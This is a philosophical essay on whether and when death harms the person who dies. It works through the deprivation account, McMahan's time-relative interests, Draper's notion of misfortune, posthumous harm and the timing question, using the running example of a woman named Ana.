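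Ana's loss is still 250 whether a colleague finishes her novel beautifully, a colleague ruins it, or it stays in a drawer, because none of these gives her another year. The 250 already includes the pleasure and achievement she would have got from finishing it herself. A desire theorist who thinks a posthumous success benefits her could add a few points to her actual life, but this would hardly affect the total.

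### A loss of internal good that is not an internal state

Ana's death deprives her of internal goods, such as enjoying her work and the company of her friends, whereas a scandal after her funeral would take away only other people's good opinion. But to say that she loses these goods is to compare her actual life with a longer one that never happens. As the comparison with Bea showed, Ana's internal well-being is never lower than it would have been, so she is never in a state of being 250 worse off.

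Suppose that which of the two futures Ana would have had depends on whether a war breaks out in her country the following spring. When she dies in her sleep, she is physically and mentally identical in both cases. Yet her death leaves her 250 worse off if there is going to be peace and 250 better off if there is going to be war, and nothing about Ana's own condition at any time she exists determines which. In that sense, the deprivation account makes the harm of death external, even though the goods death takes away are internal.

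Someone who accepts the intrinsic-change requirement need not reject the account for this reason. Dying at 40 makes a large difference to which states of body and mind Ana has over her whole existence, since she would otherwise have had forty more years of them. An undetected lie makes no such difference, so if the requirement applies to whole existences, death can meet it but the lie cannot. Many people would want to distinguish the two cases in roughly this way.

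An Epicurean can still object that the good years would have been good for Ana only if she had lived to have them, and that if she dies, nobody is there to go without them. McMahan explores this position as a fallback for people who cannot see how to answer Epicurus. On this view, continuing to live can be good for a person even though dying is not bad for them. Death would be bad in what he calls a *quasi-impersonal* way, because it excludes something that would have been good for somebody. It would be like a happy person never coming into existence. He thinks this would be enough to explain why killing is wrong and why it is not irrational to fear death.

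The fallback has the odd implication that a passer-by who pulls Ana out of the path of a bus benefits her enormously, but nothing bad happens to her if he is too slow. McMahan thinks this is consistent, because the rule that a benefit's absence must be worse for someone may hold only where the person exists in both outcomes. He nevertheless prefers to say that death is bad for the person, since death, unlike never existing, happens to actual people. The comparison between whole lives supports him, because both of the lives that the formula compares are Ana's, so it does not require a judgement about how things go for someone who never exists.

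### Discounting by psychological ties

Bradley's formula gives the same weight to a good year whenever it comes. A newborn who would have had eighty years at +10 loses 800 by dying, more than three times what Ana loses. In *The Worst Time to Die*, Bradley (2008) accepts this kind of result and argues that death is typically worse the earlier it occurs.

Many people disagree. McMahan believes that human beings begin to exist some weeks before birth, when the brain becomes capable of consciousness. If so, the formula implies that dying is worse for a fetus at 28 weeks than for a teenager. In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, McMahan adds that the same way of measuring how bad death is has shaped influential work on health care. He argues that the assumptions behind the Global Burden of Disease study imply that saving a certain number of very premature babies takes priority over saving a greater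 number of children aged around ten.

His alternative starts from Parfit's argument about what makes it rational to care about one's own future, which McMahan retells in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. A man's body is dying, and surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of one of his two identical brothers, whose own brains no longer support consciousness. If only one half had been transplanted and the other destroyed, it seems he would have survived. But two people wake up, and he cannot be both of them. Parfit concludes that the man ceases to exist, yet has most of what mattered to him in survival. So the basis for caring about a future person as one cares about oneself is the set of relations that normally make someone the same person over time, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, rather than strictly the fact that one will be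 that person.

Being the same person is all or nothing, but these relations come in degrees. Ana at 40 has strong ties to Ana at 45 and weaker ones to Ana at 80. A newborn has almost none to the adult it would become. McMahan therefore holds that how bad death is for someone depends on both the amount of good life lost and the strength of the ties between the person who dies and the later self who would have enjoyed that life. He calls this the *Time-Relative Interest Account*. An "interest" here is a stake in something, which a baby can have without wanting anything.

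Suppose that the newborn's ties to its future deserve a weight of 0.1, and Ana's a weight of 0.6.

| | Good life lost | Strength of ties | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 800 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Ana | 250 | 0.6 | 150 |

Ana's death is now the greater misfortune, though the newborn loses more good life. Using a single weight for each person is a simplification, because a person's ties to next year are usually stronger than their ties to a year decades away. The weights are only illustrative, and nobody has a way to measure them.

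McMahan noticed an apparent paradox in 1988. A newborn has a condition that will kill it at one month. Doctors can cure it, but the treatment will make the person die at 35. Most people think the doctors should go ahead if the life will be worth living. Yet on McMahan's account, dying at 35 is normally a worse misfortune than dying at one month, so the doctors seem to be exchanging a lesser misfortune for a greater one. He answers by distinguishing how much the individual has at stake at the time of death from how death affects the value of the life as a whole. A longer life can be better overall even if it ends in a worse death.

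John Broome raises a related objection with a numerical example. He imagines three possible lives divided into stages, with values of (1, −1, 4), (1, 1, 1) and (1). Their totals are 4, 3 and 1, so the first life is the best and the last is the worst. But at the first stage, the person might give the next stage a weight of 0.5 and the final stage a weight of 0.1. The future in the first life would then be worth −0.5 + 0.4, or −0.1, and the person would have a slight interest in dying at once. If that means that the life of (1) is better than the life of (1, −1, 4), the ranking is circular, with each life better than the next. McMahan replies that the ranking is not circular, because a claim about someone's interest at one time is not a claim about which life is better.

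This reply saves the account from contradiction but limits its scope. As McMahan describes it, the account concerns what it is rational for someone to care about, for their own sake, at a particular time. It leaves in place the judgement that the newborn's *life* would have been better by 800 if it had continued. People who find a baby's death less tragic than a young adult's may be responding to the weaker ties, as he thinks, but they may also be thinking of the young adult's plans and of how much other people have invested in them.

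Discounting by these weights changes the size of the loss, but the loss is still a comparison with a life that did not happen, not an internal state. The weights depend partly on Ana's mind at 40, since each tie connects her memories and intentions at that age to her later self at 60 or 75. Because Ana dies before reaching those ages, that later self never exists.

McMahan also objects that if dying immediately after coming into existence is a terrible harm, it should be profoundly important to prevent the existence of anyone who would die in this way, but it is not. According to the blog post *Early Death vs. Non-Existence* (2013), Bradley answers that it is not always important to prevent great harms. This is less strange than it sounds, because the formula measures the newborn's loss of 800 against living to 80. If nobody had conceived the child, it would not have had those eighty years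 either, so preventing its existence would remove the harm without giving anyone the good that the death took away.

### Someone who would have died anyway

The formula depends on what would have happened if the person had not died, so it can count a death that seems tragic as only a small loss. Rubio adapts a case from McMahan about Phillip, a 20-year-old whom a careless driver kills at noon. Nobody knows that Phillip also has an aneurysm, which would have killed him a week later. If a year of his life is worth 10, a week is worth about 0.2, so he loses only about 0.2 by dying in the accident. The loss may be even smaller, because the most similar world in which he does not die at exactly noon may be one in which the same car kills him a second later.

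However, the small number seems right in some cases of this kind. McMahan describes two young men, Joe and Schmoe, who step in front of a bus. Schmoe is healthy. Joe has an undetected disease that would have killed him within two months. If a bystander knew this and could pull only one clear, it would be better to save Schmoe, other things being equal, because he has more to lose.

In another of McMahan's cases, a soldier called Ivan shoots and kills a young cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade. If Ivan had missed, a second soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer a few seconds later. Nobody would conclude that the officer lost only a few seconds of life.

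McMahan suggests that the difference lies in the causes. He proposes judging how bad a death was overall by imagining away the whole chain of causes that led to it. Without the chain that led to Ivan's shot, there is no battle and no war, so Boris is no threat and the officer lives for decades. Without the chain that led to the bus accident, Joe still has his disease. This fits the cases, but it depends on separating the causes of a death from its background conditions. Ivan's birth was also necessary for the shot, but McMahan does not want to imagine that away, and he admits that he has no analysis of the distinction. The proposal also gives a doubtful answer if Boris is a private enemy who has followed the officer from England and has nothing to do with the war. It then implies that the officer's death deprived him of only seconds of life, though it is hard to see why Boris's motives should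 matter so much.

McMahan's other suggestion is more helpful. Joe's mother will not be consoled to hear that he would soon have died anyway, and she is right not to be, because her son has lost the future that most young men have. He lost it because of both the bus, which killed him, and the disease, which would have killed him if the bus had not.

Bradley's formula can accommodate this if we specify which event we are evaluating. The accident deprived Phillip of a week. *Dying young, from whatever cause,* deprived him of far more, because the nearest world in which he does not die young contains neither the accident nor the fatal aneurysm. If he would have had sixty more years at +10 a year, the loss is 600. Both figures are correct, and people need both. A surgeon deciding whether to treat one of two fatal conditions has to know how long the patient would survive the other, while a grieving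 parent is usually thinking about all the years the child would have had.

The size of the loss depends on which alternative we compare death with, which is a further sign that the loss is not a state of the person. A toothache is equally painful whatever we compare it with. Phillip lost 0.2 by dying compared with one alternative and 600 compared with another, and nothing in his body or mind makes only one of these the real loss.

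A similar point applies to deaths in extreme old age. McMahan imagines Gerry, who dies of a heart attack when his body is so worn out that something else would soon have killed him. The heart attack itself deprives him of little. But ageing, disease and death together deprive him, like everyone else, of an indefinitely long future, and McMahan accepts that this is a misfortune for us all. He thinks people pity Joe more because Gerry lived as long as a person can reasonably expect to, and Joe did not.

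### The lamp that nobody found

Reasonable expectations are also central to an objection Kai Draper raises in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death* (1999). Draper discusses an example in which Fred Feldman imagines dying in a plane crash. Feldman's life would be worth 500 to him if he died in the crash and 1,100 if he survived to enjoy his retirement. Using a formula much like Bradley's, Feldman calculates that the crash would have a value of −600 for him and concludes that it would be a terrible misfortune.

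Draper accepts Feldman's calculation but not the conclusion. If Draper had found Aladdin's lamp today, a genie would have granted him three wishes and his life would have gone vastly better. By Feldman's formula, then, failing to find the lamp is much worse for Draper than dying in a plane crash would be for Feldman. Yet failing to find it is no misfortune, and it would be absurd to be upset about it. Draper therefore distinguishes what is *comparatively bad*, meaning worse than the alternative, from a *genuine evil*, which merits distress or another negative emotion. Epicurus could agree that death is comparatively bad and still say that it is nothing to worry about.

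Draper suggests that whether missing out on a benefit is a misfortune often depends on how likely the benefit was. If unexpected jury duty kept him from taking a long-planned trip to Barcelona with his closest friends, he would lose much less than he would have gained from the lamp, but it would be a misfortune because he was about to go. Similarly, it is a misfortune to pick the right lottery numbers and then drop the ticket down a storm drain, but not usually to pick the wrong numbers.

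He turns this into a principle. Suppose someone is highly likely to receive a large benefit, knows this, and hopes for it. Other things being equal, an event that prevents them from receiving it, and so from having a much better life, is a misfortune, and severe disappointment is a fitting response. The principle applies easily to Ana, who at 40 and in good health could expect decades more and surely hoped for them. Draper thinks it also explains why people do not mind having missed the time before they were born, since they were never likely to be alive then.

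Draper offers this only as a sufficient condition. It would fail as a necessary one, because early death could still be dreadful for a newborn, who hopes for nothing, or for people in a world full of plague, who could not count on reaching old age. The principle is also little help in judging whether death is bad for the very old. Nagel compared inevitable death to six months of inevitable agony, but Draper considers the comparison hasty, because agony is distressing by nature and missing out on something is not. People are not distressed, for example, by their inevitable failure to be omnipotent. Draper still concludes that death at any age is usually a serious evil.

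Bradley prefers to keep the formula as it is. Rubio reports that Bradley separates how harmful an event is from how it is rational to feel about it, so not finding the lamp could be a grave harm that merits no concern. This is consistent, but it makes "harm" a less useful word, since every moment without a genie would count as a grave harm. It seems better to say that the formula measures how much worse off an event leaves someone than they would have been, and that an event must meet a further condition to count as a misfortune. The deprivation account then explains what Ana loses and how much, and Draper's principle helps explain why this loss deserves grief while countless larger ones do not. But neither likelihood nor hope makes the loss internal to her, because the likelihood of her future depended on circumstances as well as her health, and she had her hopes only while that future was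 still possible.

### Equal losses with and without a death

Rubio thinks that even losses of ordinary and likely goods show that the account leaves something out. In his first case, an epidemic kills everyone in a remote village. The villagers would otherwise have had many more years of middling quality. There is no danger of the disease spreading, and nobody elsewhere misses them. He compares this with three events in which nobody dies:

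- Card sharps find a flaw in a casino game and have a 90% chance of winning millions. They are unlucky, and go on to have middling lives instead of very good ones.
- A pension fund loses money on a bad investment and has to cut every retiree's monthly payment by a fifteenth.
- Hackers take a dating site offline for a day. Many people miss the partner they would have met, and never find anyone else.

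Rubio stipulates that the total loss is the same in every case but does not specify the figures. For example, 100 villagers might lose 250 each, 50 card sharps 500 each, 10,000 retirees 2.5 each and 500 users of the dating site 50 each, for a total of 25,000 in each case. If the deprivation account measures everything that matters, the four events should be equally bad for their victims taken together. But Rubio thinks that the epidemic is clearly much worse, and that anyone who could prevent only one of the four should prevent the epidemic. Draper's point about likelihood does not explain the difference, because the sharps and the retirees had good reason to expect what they lost.

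The cases are an imperfect test. The pension cut imposes a small loss on each of thousands of people, and many philosophers doubt that small losses to many people can together be as bad as a death. That doubt concerns how to combine harms to different people, and they can hold it whatever they think makes death bad. In the casino case, the sharps would have won at the casino's expense, and it is not obvious that anyone should want to help the sharps.

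Rubio also cites psychological research which found that people treat life as a "sacred value" and resist trading it for other things. He takes this to confirm that people will judge deaths worse than equal losses of other kinds. But the finding may equally weaken his argument, because if people refuse to weigh lives against other goods at all, their verdict about the village may not reflect a careful judgement that its inhabitants lost more than 250 each.

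The dating site is the hardest case to dismiss, and it is a fairer test with only one person. Suppose Ana lives past 40 but misses her only chance to meet someone she would have loved. Her next forty years are worth 200 to her instead of 450. She loses 250, the same amount she loses by dying in the original case. Most people would still think it far worse for her to die.

A deprivation theorist can explain part of this reaction without treating death as a special kind of harm. If Ana dies, she gets nothing more, but if she misses the relationship, she still gets another 200. People asked which event is worse may be comparing how much she has left, while the formula measures how much she has lost. Similarly, the villagers end up with much shorter lives than the card sharps, and many people think it matters more to help those who have had less.

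It may not explain the whole reaction, and Rubio thinks it would be odd to respond so differently to losses of equal value. He says the same difficulty faces any view on which death is bad only because of its effects on other things that matter. We can test whether he is right by adjusting the figures again so that Ana is left with the same amount in both cases. Suppose she survives for forty years that would have been worth 250 to her but are now worth nothing, because the pleasures exactly balance the pains. The formula now gives the same loss and the same remaining value whether she lives or dies. Some people will still think dying would be worse for her, because as long as she is alive, there is still somebody there.

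## When the dead person is worse off

If Ana survives for forty years in which pain exactly cancels pleasure, she at least exists during those years. If she dies instead, it is hard to say when her loss occurs, because her days before death go just as they would have gone anyway, and afterwards she does not exist to be doing badly.

Most harms make a person worse off at particular times. Luper (2007), in *Mortal Harm*, uses the example of a stubbed toe, which is bad for its owner exactly when it hurts. Any harm to internal well-being should be like this, because internal well-being depends on how a person is at particular times. So anyone who claims that death harms Ana's internal well-being has to identify a time when she is worse off and still has a body and a mind.

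"When is the stubbing bad for you?" could mean "When is it *true* that the stubbing is bad for you?", to which Luper answers "Eternally, if ever". It could also mean "At which times are you worse off because of it?", and the answer is then a few minutes on Tuesday afternoon. The timing question is of this second kind, since it is about the times at which Ana is worse off.

### Existing at some time, and existing at that time

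Epicurus's remark that "when death is come, we are not" can support two requirements for harm. The first is that a person must exist at some time to be harmed. Nagel accepts this, which is why he says that Beethoven's childlessness was not a misfortune for the children he never had. Ana meets this requirement because she lived for forty years. The second is that a person must exist *at the time when they are worse off*, and it is much harder to see how Ana's death could meet this one.

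Even under the stronger demand, the victim need not exist when the harmful event takes place. Heathwood (2026), in *Posthumous Harm*, imagines a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where Jules will be born two years later. The dumping may well harm Jules. Heathwood therefore limits McMahan's existence requirement so that an event is intrinsically bad for someone at a time only if that person exists at that time. The waste is bad for Jules because of the illness it causes, and Jules exists while ill.

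In this form, the requirement is too weak for Epicurus's argument. An event after Ana's death could still harm her if the harm itself occurred during her life. A harm with no date would also satisfy the requirement trivially, because there would be no time at which she had to exist.

### Before death: a desire that was doomed all along

George Pitcher dates the harm to the victim's lifetime. As Hauskeller (2017) explains, Pitcher argues in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) that the person harmed is the "ante-mortem person", who was once alive, not the "post-mortem person", who is dead. Joel Feinberg took a similar view of the interests that death and later events defeat.

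Suppose Ana cares deeply about her good name. A year after her death, a rival persuades everyone that she plagiarised her early novels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitcher would say that the slander makes it true that her reputation *was going to be* damaged. On this view, it harms her at exactly the times when she wanted her reputation to stay intact. So Ana was already worse off at 35, even when she felt cheerful, because she wanted something that she was not going to get. Her death harms her in the same way. She was already worse off at 38 because she wanted to finish her novel and was going to die at 40 without finishing it.

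This sounds as if a future event changes the past, and Ernest Partridge objected to posthumous harm because "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life". Pitcher's defenders reply that the slander changes nothing that happened at 35 and only determines whether something was true then. Heathwood illustrates this with Mia, who lights a cigarette today and announces that it is the last she will ever smoke. If she smokes another in five years, that will make it true that today's cigarette was not her last, without changing today's cigarette. Similarly, what happens in the future determines whether a desire about the future is frustrated or fulfilled.

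James Stacey Taylor, who rejects posthumous harm, accepts that later events can make earlier claims true in this way. But he thinks Pitcher's defenders still have to show that such events can make it true that somebody suffered a *harm*. Heathwood answers that this takes only one more step and no further influence on the past. If a person suffers a harm whenever she has a frustrated desire, and the slander makes it true that Ana's desire was frustrated, then she suffered a harm while she had the desire.

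That seems to answer the worry about causation, but the argument now depends entirely on the principle that a frustrated desire is enough for harm. Imagine two versions of Ana's life that match in every bodily and mental detail until she dies at 40. The rival spreads the slander in the first version but decides against it in the second. Pitcher has to say that Ana was worse off for years in the first version, although her body and mind were no different. This harm falls within her lifetime, but it is still relational, and anyone who accepts the intrinsic-change requirement will deny that it is a harm. Belshaw criticises Pitcher's view for this reason, and Velleman rejects it because he thinks a person's present well-being does not depend on what happens later.

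*Mortal Harm* defends the view that death harms people before they die, using an example in which the victim survives. A man accidentally cuts off another driver, Spiteman, who will take revenge next month by convincing the man's fiancée that he is a notorious criminal. She will still marry him in two months, but she will loathe him while pretending to love him. Luper thinks this already sets back the man's present interest in having her love when they marry, though he notices nothing. But it is at least as natural to say that the man is doing fine this month and that things will go badly for him once she starts to loathe him. The harm can be dated to that later time because he will still be alive, so the example gives little support for dating it earlier.

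#### Desires that lapse

Desires that people no longer have raise another difficulty. Richard Brandt imagines that his six-year-old son wants to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. If the son has lost all interest by then, it is hard to believe that skipping the ride harms him. Likewise, by the time anything happens after a person's death, that person no longer has any desires about it.

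Parfit replies that some desires are conditional on their own persistence and others are not. Someone who wants to go for a walk this evening usually wants to go only if they still feel like it then. But nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it once they are dead. On this view, the boy's desire lapsed harmlessly, whereas burying a man who wanted cremation frustrates a desire that still counts after his death.

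Heathwood tests this by supposing that the boy had insisted, at six, that he wanted the ride at fifty *even if* he no longer wanted it then. His desire would not have been conditional on his still having it at fifty, but it still seems implausible that missing the ride is in any way bad for him. It also doesn't help to say that people can ignore an old desire only if they dropped it by changing their minds, because if the son had lost his desire through a blow to the head, it would seem just as safe to ignore it.

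A defender of Pitcher could say that missing the ride harmed the boy, but that this harm is past and people may reasonably disregard past harms. Parfit imagines a patient who either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow, and who won't remember it afterwards in either case. Most people would hope to have had the ten hours yesterday. But if past harms matter so little, the harm to Ana's good name would also matter little by the time anyone could decide whether to slander her. Heathwood notes that the comparison may fail, because it is less clear that people may discount past frustrations than past pains, or that third parties may discount them at all.

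#### Goods that Ana never wanted

Frustrated desires cannot explain all of the harm of dying, whatever one thinks about slander. *Whole-Life Welfarism* (Bramble 2014) describes Luna, who would have developed a deep interest in poetry and pursued it happily for years if she had not died. She never wanted this while she was alive so, as with the projects view, there is no desire that could be used to date the loss.

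Luper can include such goods by suggesting that, throughout people's lives, it may be in their interest for their lives as a whole to go as well as possible. Luna then had a stake in her future enjoyment of poetry even before she cared about it. But this spreads the harm of an early death over the entire life. When Ana and Bea are both six and otherwise alike, Ana would already be worse off because Bea will live to 80 and she will not. An observer might reasonably say that Ana has less to look forward to, but probably wouldn't say that she is having a worse afternoon.

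If the harm is dated before death, the victim is alive when it occurs. But Ana's internal well-being is then unaffected, and she suffers the harm on days when nothing is wrong with her.

### At death: the event that ensures the loss

Julian Lamont dates the harm to the moment an event ensures that a person will not keep or get a good that was otherwise available. The encyclopedia calls such an event an *ensuring event*. Ana's death ensures that she will have no more good years, so on Lamont's view she incurs the loss just as she dies. This view is attractive because it places the harm at the same time as the harmful event.

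One objection in the encyclopedia is that harms often come later than the events responsible for them. If you catch the flu on Monday and feel ill from Thursday, the infection seems to make you worse off from Thursday. The same seems true of events that only deprive you of good things. *Mortal Harm* gives the example of an enemy who orders someone to drug you unconscious for the next month. The order seems to harm you during that month, even if nothing could have stopped the drugging once your enemy gave the order.

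Lamont could reply that an infected person has already suffered a *loss* on Monday, because Thursday's good health is no longer available to them. People do ordinarily say that a gambler loses the money when the horse falls, even if he would not have spent it until Christmas. But that is when the loss becomes settled, which may not be a time when the gambler is worse off.

The two dates can differ even when someone dies. Suppose a clot formed in one of Ana's arteries at dinner, and from then on no doctor could have saved her. The event that ensured her death happened while she was enjoying her soup. If the harm falls at that moment, it coincides with neither her death nor any change in how she felt. The clot altered her body, but a small clot is not itself a loss of forty years. It is so serious because those years will not follow.

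Luper also objects that Lamont cannot treat posthumous events in the same way. Slander after Ana's death may ensure that she will lose her good name, but she no longer exists to incur the loss. Luper wants one account of how death and posthumous events harm people, and suggests that Lamont might call the ensuring event *indirectly* harmful and date the direct harm earlier, while the victim is alive. That would turn Lamont's view into a version of Pitcher's. Someone who denies that slander harms the dead does not need a common account and can ignore this objection.

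On Lamont's view, the harm occurs at the exact moment Ana's existence ends. But nothing in her state at that moment amounts to being 250 worse off, and the size of the loss still depends on the years she would otherwise have lived.

### After death: the years she would have enjoyed

Neil Feit and Ben Bradley look for the harm in those years. A sedative that makes someone miss a joyous occasion seems to make her worse off during the occasion, and Feit and Bradley extend this to death. On Bradley's version, as *Mortal Harm* reports it, Ana's death is bad for her at exactly the times when her life would have been going well if she had survived.

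To compare the two outcomes year by year, Bradley sets Ana's well-being at zero for each year after her death. The comparison below uses the version of her future with thirty good years followed by ten bad ones.

| Ana's age, had she lived | Well-being per year if she had lived | Well-being per year, since she is dead | Yearly difference | Difference over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 70 | +10 | 0 | −10 | −300 |
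| 70 to 80 | −5 | 0 | +5 | +50 |
| Whole period | | | | −250 |

The yearly differences add up to the loss that Bradley's formula gives when it compares her two lives as wholes. They also give it a kind of calendar. Ana's death is bad for her for thirty years, then good for her for ten, and from what would have been her eightieth birthday it makes no difference to her at all. (The sum matches the value of the whole life only if that value is the total of its parts, which Velleman denies.)

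The calendar fits some things people say. On what would have been Ana's fiftieth birthday, a friend might think about what she is missing *now*. And when someone dies to escape a year of agony, her family may think, during that year, that she is better off. Luper concedes that ordinary speech supports Feit and Bradley. But he thinks this support is not enough if nobody can make clear sense of the claim that a dead person is worse off.

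#### How something can be true of the dead

Part of the difficulty is that things can apparently have properties only while they exist. One of two common responses comes from *four-dimensionalists*, who hold that past and future things are just as real as present ones and differ only in their location in time. On this view, we can talk about Socrates just as we can talk about someone in another city, and it can be true of him today that he lacks joy.

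David-Hillel Ruben offers another solution. He thinks that a thing must exist to change in its intrinsic properties, but not to undergo what philosophers call a *Cambridge change*, which is a change that happens only because of how the thing is related to something else. For example, when a class discusses Socrates, he acquires the property of being discussed by that class, though nothing happens to him.

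Either proposal allows Feit and Bradley to say truly that Ana lacks pleasure ten years after her death. But it doesn't follow that she is doing badly, since a doorknob also lacks pleasure and nobody thinks it is doing badly. The more serious question is whether Ana's lack of everything good gives her a *level* of well-being, even a level of zero.

#### A coma, a corpse and a stone

According to Bradley, one way for a living person to have zero well-being at a time is for nothing to be intrinsically good or bad for them then, which only requires lacking certain properties. In a passage Bramble quotes, he adds that non-existent objects lack properties too.

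Bradley also argues from a coma case. Suppose a falling anvil is about to hit Kris, and it will either kill him instantly or put him in a coma for ten years, after which he will die without waking. As in Nagel's coma case, it seems reasonable for Kris not to care which happens. Bradley infers that the two futures have the same value for him. If Kris's well-being would be zero during the ten years in a coma, it must also be zero during the same ten years spent dead.

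In his review of Bradley's book, Luper accepts that Kris can be indifferent between the two futures, but not that he has a level of well-being when he is dead. The good and bad things Kris gets during the ten years add up to zero in both futures, which is enough to explain his indifference. That sum doesn't show that Kris has a well-being level of zero, because the good and bad things that Luper's shoe gets on any given day also add up to zero, and the shoe has no level of well-being.

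Luper prefers a different test, on which someone has a level of well-being at a time only if they have the capacity for good or bad things at that time. In *Mortal Harm* he calls a creature with this capacity *responsive*. A person in a reversible coma passes the test, because the coma blocks the capacity without destroying it, but a corpse or a stone does not. If he is right, a coma from which Ana recovers can make her worse off while it lasts, but her death cannot make her worse off while she is dead.

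Bradley and Luper disagree even about the living. Bradley describes Marsha, who from birth has no capacity for anything intrinsically good or bad, and Greg, who has a normal capacity but never gets anything good or bad. Bradley thinks both have a well-being level of zero, while Luper thinks only Greg does. Intuitions about Marsha are probably too weak to settle the disagreement, especially since few people have a firm idea of what it would be to have well-being without the capacity for it.

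Bradley agrees that a shoe has no level of well-being, so he needs to say how a dead person differs from a shoe. He suggests that a dead person has a positive or negative level at *some* time in *some* possible world, whereas a shoe never could. Luper replies by comparing well-being to temperature. The number five has no temperature, which is different from having a temperature of zero. A person does have a temperature, but it would be absurd to conclude that she still has one a thousand years after her body has turned to dust. It is not clear why she should still have a level of well-being then if she has no temperature. Bradley's suggestion also seems to imply that Ana had a well-being of zero throughout the Middle Ages.

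Bramble goes further and denies that even a comatose person is at zero. Suppose Rip has a very happy childhood and a very happy adult life, with 240 years of unconsciousness in between. His happy years total sixty, at +10 each. If the unconscious years count as zeros, his average is 600 divided by 300, or 2 a year, which suggests he was barely content. Bramble thinks most people would say his average was very high, which is the result we get if we leave out the unconscious years and divide by 60.

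This is less damaging to Bradley than it looks. He can say that people count only Rip's conscious years when they think about his average, just as a driver's average speed may leave out the hours parked overnight. And Bradley's formula uses totals, which are the same whether or not the unconscious years are counted.

Bramble also compares well-being to the volume of a sound. If you turn a radio all the way down, you get no sound, rather than a sound of zero volume. He concludes that *nobody* can have a well-being of zero. This seems too strong, because someone whose pleasures and pains exactly balance over an afternoon still has experiences, and zero is the natural figure for their well-being during that time. But the analogy fits a person with no experiences quite well.

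If Bramble is right about comas and Ana lost a good year of life to one, the harm to her would have no date either, because she would have no level of well-being during that year to compare with the one she would otherwise have had. Yet almost everyone thinks that losing the year would be bad for her, so the lack of a date would be a poor reason for Epicureans to deny that death is a harm. An Epicurean could insist that the coma differs because Ana wakes up afterwards, but she may wake up exactly as well off as she would have been, so it is hard to see when the missing year harms her.

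Luper's objection to Bradley seems the stronger one. We can stipulate that the dead have a well-being of zero, which is useful for arithmetic, but that zero would mean only that Ana gets nothing in a given year, which everybody already accepts. Even if the dead really had a well-being of zero, the harm would not be internal, because internal well-being depends on how a person is at the times they exist, and every entry in Bradley's calendar falls after Ana has stopped existing.

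### At no time, or eternally

Asked when death is bad for the person who dies, Fred Feldman answered "eternally". He meant that if Ana's death is bad for her, this is always true, just as it is always true that 6 is less than 7. The comparison between her two lives does not start being true on a particular day. *Mortal Harm* reports that several of Feldman's critics thought he had answered the wrong question, because they wanted to know at which times a person is worse off, and it is unbelievable that Ana's death makes her worse off both in the Stone Age and next Thursday.

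Taken as an answer to the question he was addressing, Feldman's claim seems correct. It leaves room for a different answer to the timing question, which is that there are *no* times at which Ana is worse off. Jens Johansson named this view *atemporalism*: death is bad for the person who dies, but not at any time. It rejects the Epicurean presumption that whatever is bad for someone must make them worse off at some time. (The suggestion that Ana is worse off at an *indefinite* time is less of a rival than it appears. William Grey takes it to mean that the period has blurred edges, as the onset of baldness does, but a blurred period still has to fall before, at or after her death, and Grey himself places it after.)

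Bramble explains that an event can harm someone by lowering their *lifetime* well-being, even if it doesn't lower their well-being at any moment. If Ana had lived, her life as a whole would have been worth 550, but it is actually worth 300. Bramble adds that every leading theory of lifetime well-being allows for this kind of harm. A desire theorist can compare how far each life fulfils her desires, and someone who values achievement can compare how far she reaches her central goals.

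Bradley mainly worries that this sets death apart from other harms. A broken leg is bad because it makes someone worse off while it heals. If death is bad for a completely different reason, we may be unable to compare the two or say how many broken legs would be worth enduring to avoid an early death.

Bramble treats the broken leg like death. On his view, nothing is bad merely because it makes someone worse off at a particular time, and sickness and injury are bad only when they lower the value of a person's whole life. He accepts the surprising consequence that one more short, mild headache may not be bad at all, because it may make no difference to the value of someone's life even though they are worse off while it lasts.

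That is a serious drawback, but atemporalists can probably avoid it. If the value of a life is the total of the good and bad in it, a broken leg lowers the total by making some weeks worse, and death lowers it by removing weeks. Both losses are in the same units, so they are easy to compare. A headache also lowers the total, by a tiny amount. The worry is more pressing for people who, like Velleman, deny that a life's value is a total, but they already have to explain how the value of a life relates to the value of its days.

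Atemporalism doesn't have to assign the dead a level of well-being, or claim that a person is already harmed in early childhood by having desires that her death will frustrate. It also correctly implies that Ana's internal well-being is never lower than it would have been had she lived. However, it won't satisfy someone who wants the harm to be something Ana undergoes, because it locates the harm only in how little her life contained. The harm therefore remains external, as it does on any deprivation account that compares whole lives.

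### Two times together

Philosophers who think that fulfilled desires are good for people face the question of when a frustrated desire harms someone, even when nobody dies. Suppose Fabienne has just become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers. She learns that the team played in the 2018 World Series and wants it to have won, but it lost. If the harm occurs at the time the desire is about, Fabienne was worse off in 2018, before she had any interest in baseball. Heathwood finds this hard to accept. If the harm instead occurs when the person has the desire, Fabienne's case is not a problem, but this view implies that Brandt's son was worse off at six because of a ride he did not take at fifty.

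Duncan Purves proposes that the harm occurs at the time of the desire and the time when it would have been fulfilled, taken together as a single period that may have a gap in the middle. If Ana at 40 wants to hold her published novel at 42, and death prevents it, the period of harm is made up of the days she wanted the book and the day she would have held it.

A desire and the event that would satisfy it may both be necessary for the benefit, and Purves's view gives neither priority. Similarly, a game of chess by post may be played on a Monday in March and a Friday in May, and it would be a mistake to ask on which day the players really played it.

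But the proposal still has some trouble with the existence requirement, because Ana exists for only part of the scattered period. On the usual version of the requirement, the victim must exist throughout the period, though a more lenient version might require only that she exist for some of it. Eden Lin, who prefers to date the benefit to whichever comes later, the desire or its object, saw the same difficulty and added the condition that the person must exist at that time. With this condition, nothing that happens after Ana's death can harm her by frustrating her desires.

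Purves's dating also does little to explain the harm of death. It applies only to goods Ana already wanted, so it gives no date to her loss of a friendship or a taste for poetry she would have acquired at 60. Where it does apply, the harm is a relation between Ana's desire and a later day on which it goes unfulfilled. The desire is in her mind, but what makes the relation a harm is outside her.

### Accepting the harm of death without posthumous harm

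Several of these answers treat death and posthumous slander alike, so it can seem that anyone who accepts that one is a harm must accept that the other is too. Feinberg, following Barbara Levenbook, defined death as the first moment at which a person does not exist. On that definition, death is itself a posthumous event, and any argument that rules out posthumous harm would seem to rule out harm by death as well.

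The definition matters less than it appears to, because Ana's life contains forty years instead of eighty whether her death takes place at her last moment or just after it. Slander a year later doesn't change how long she lived. Heathwood notes that a hedonist can consistently accept the deprivation account and deny posthumous harm, since death, unlike the slander, changes the balance of pleasure in Ana's life.

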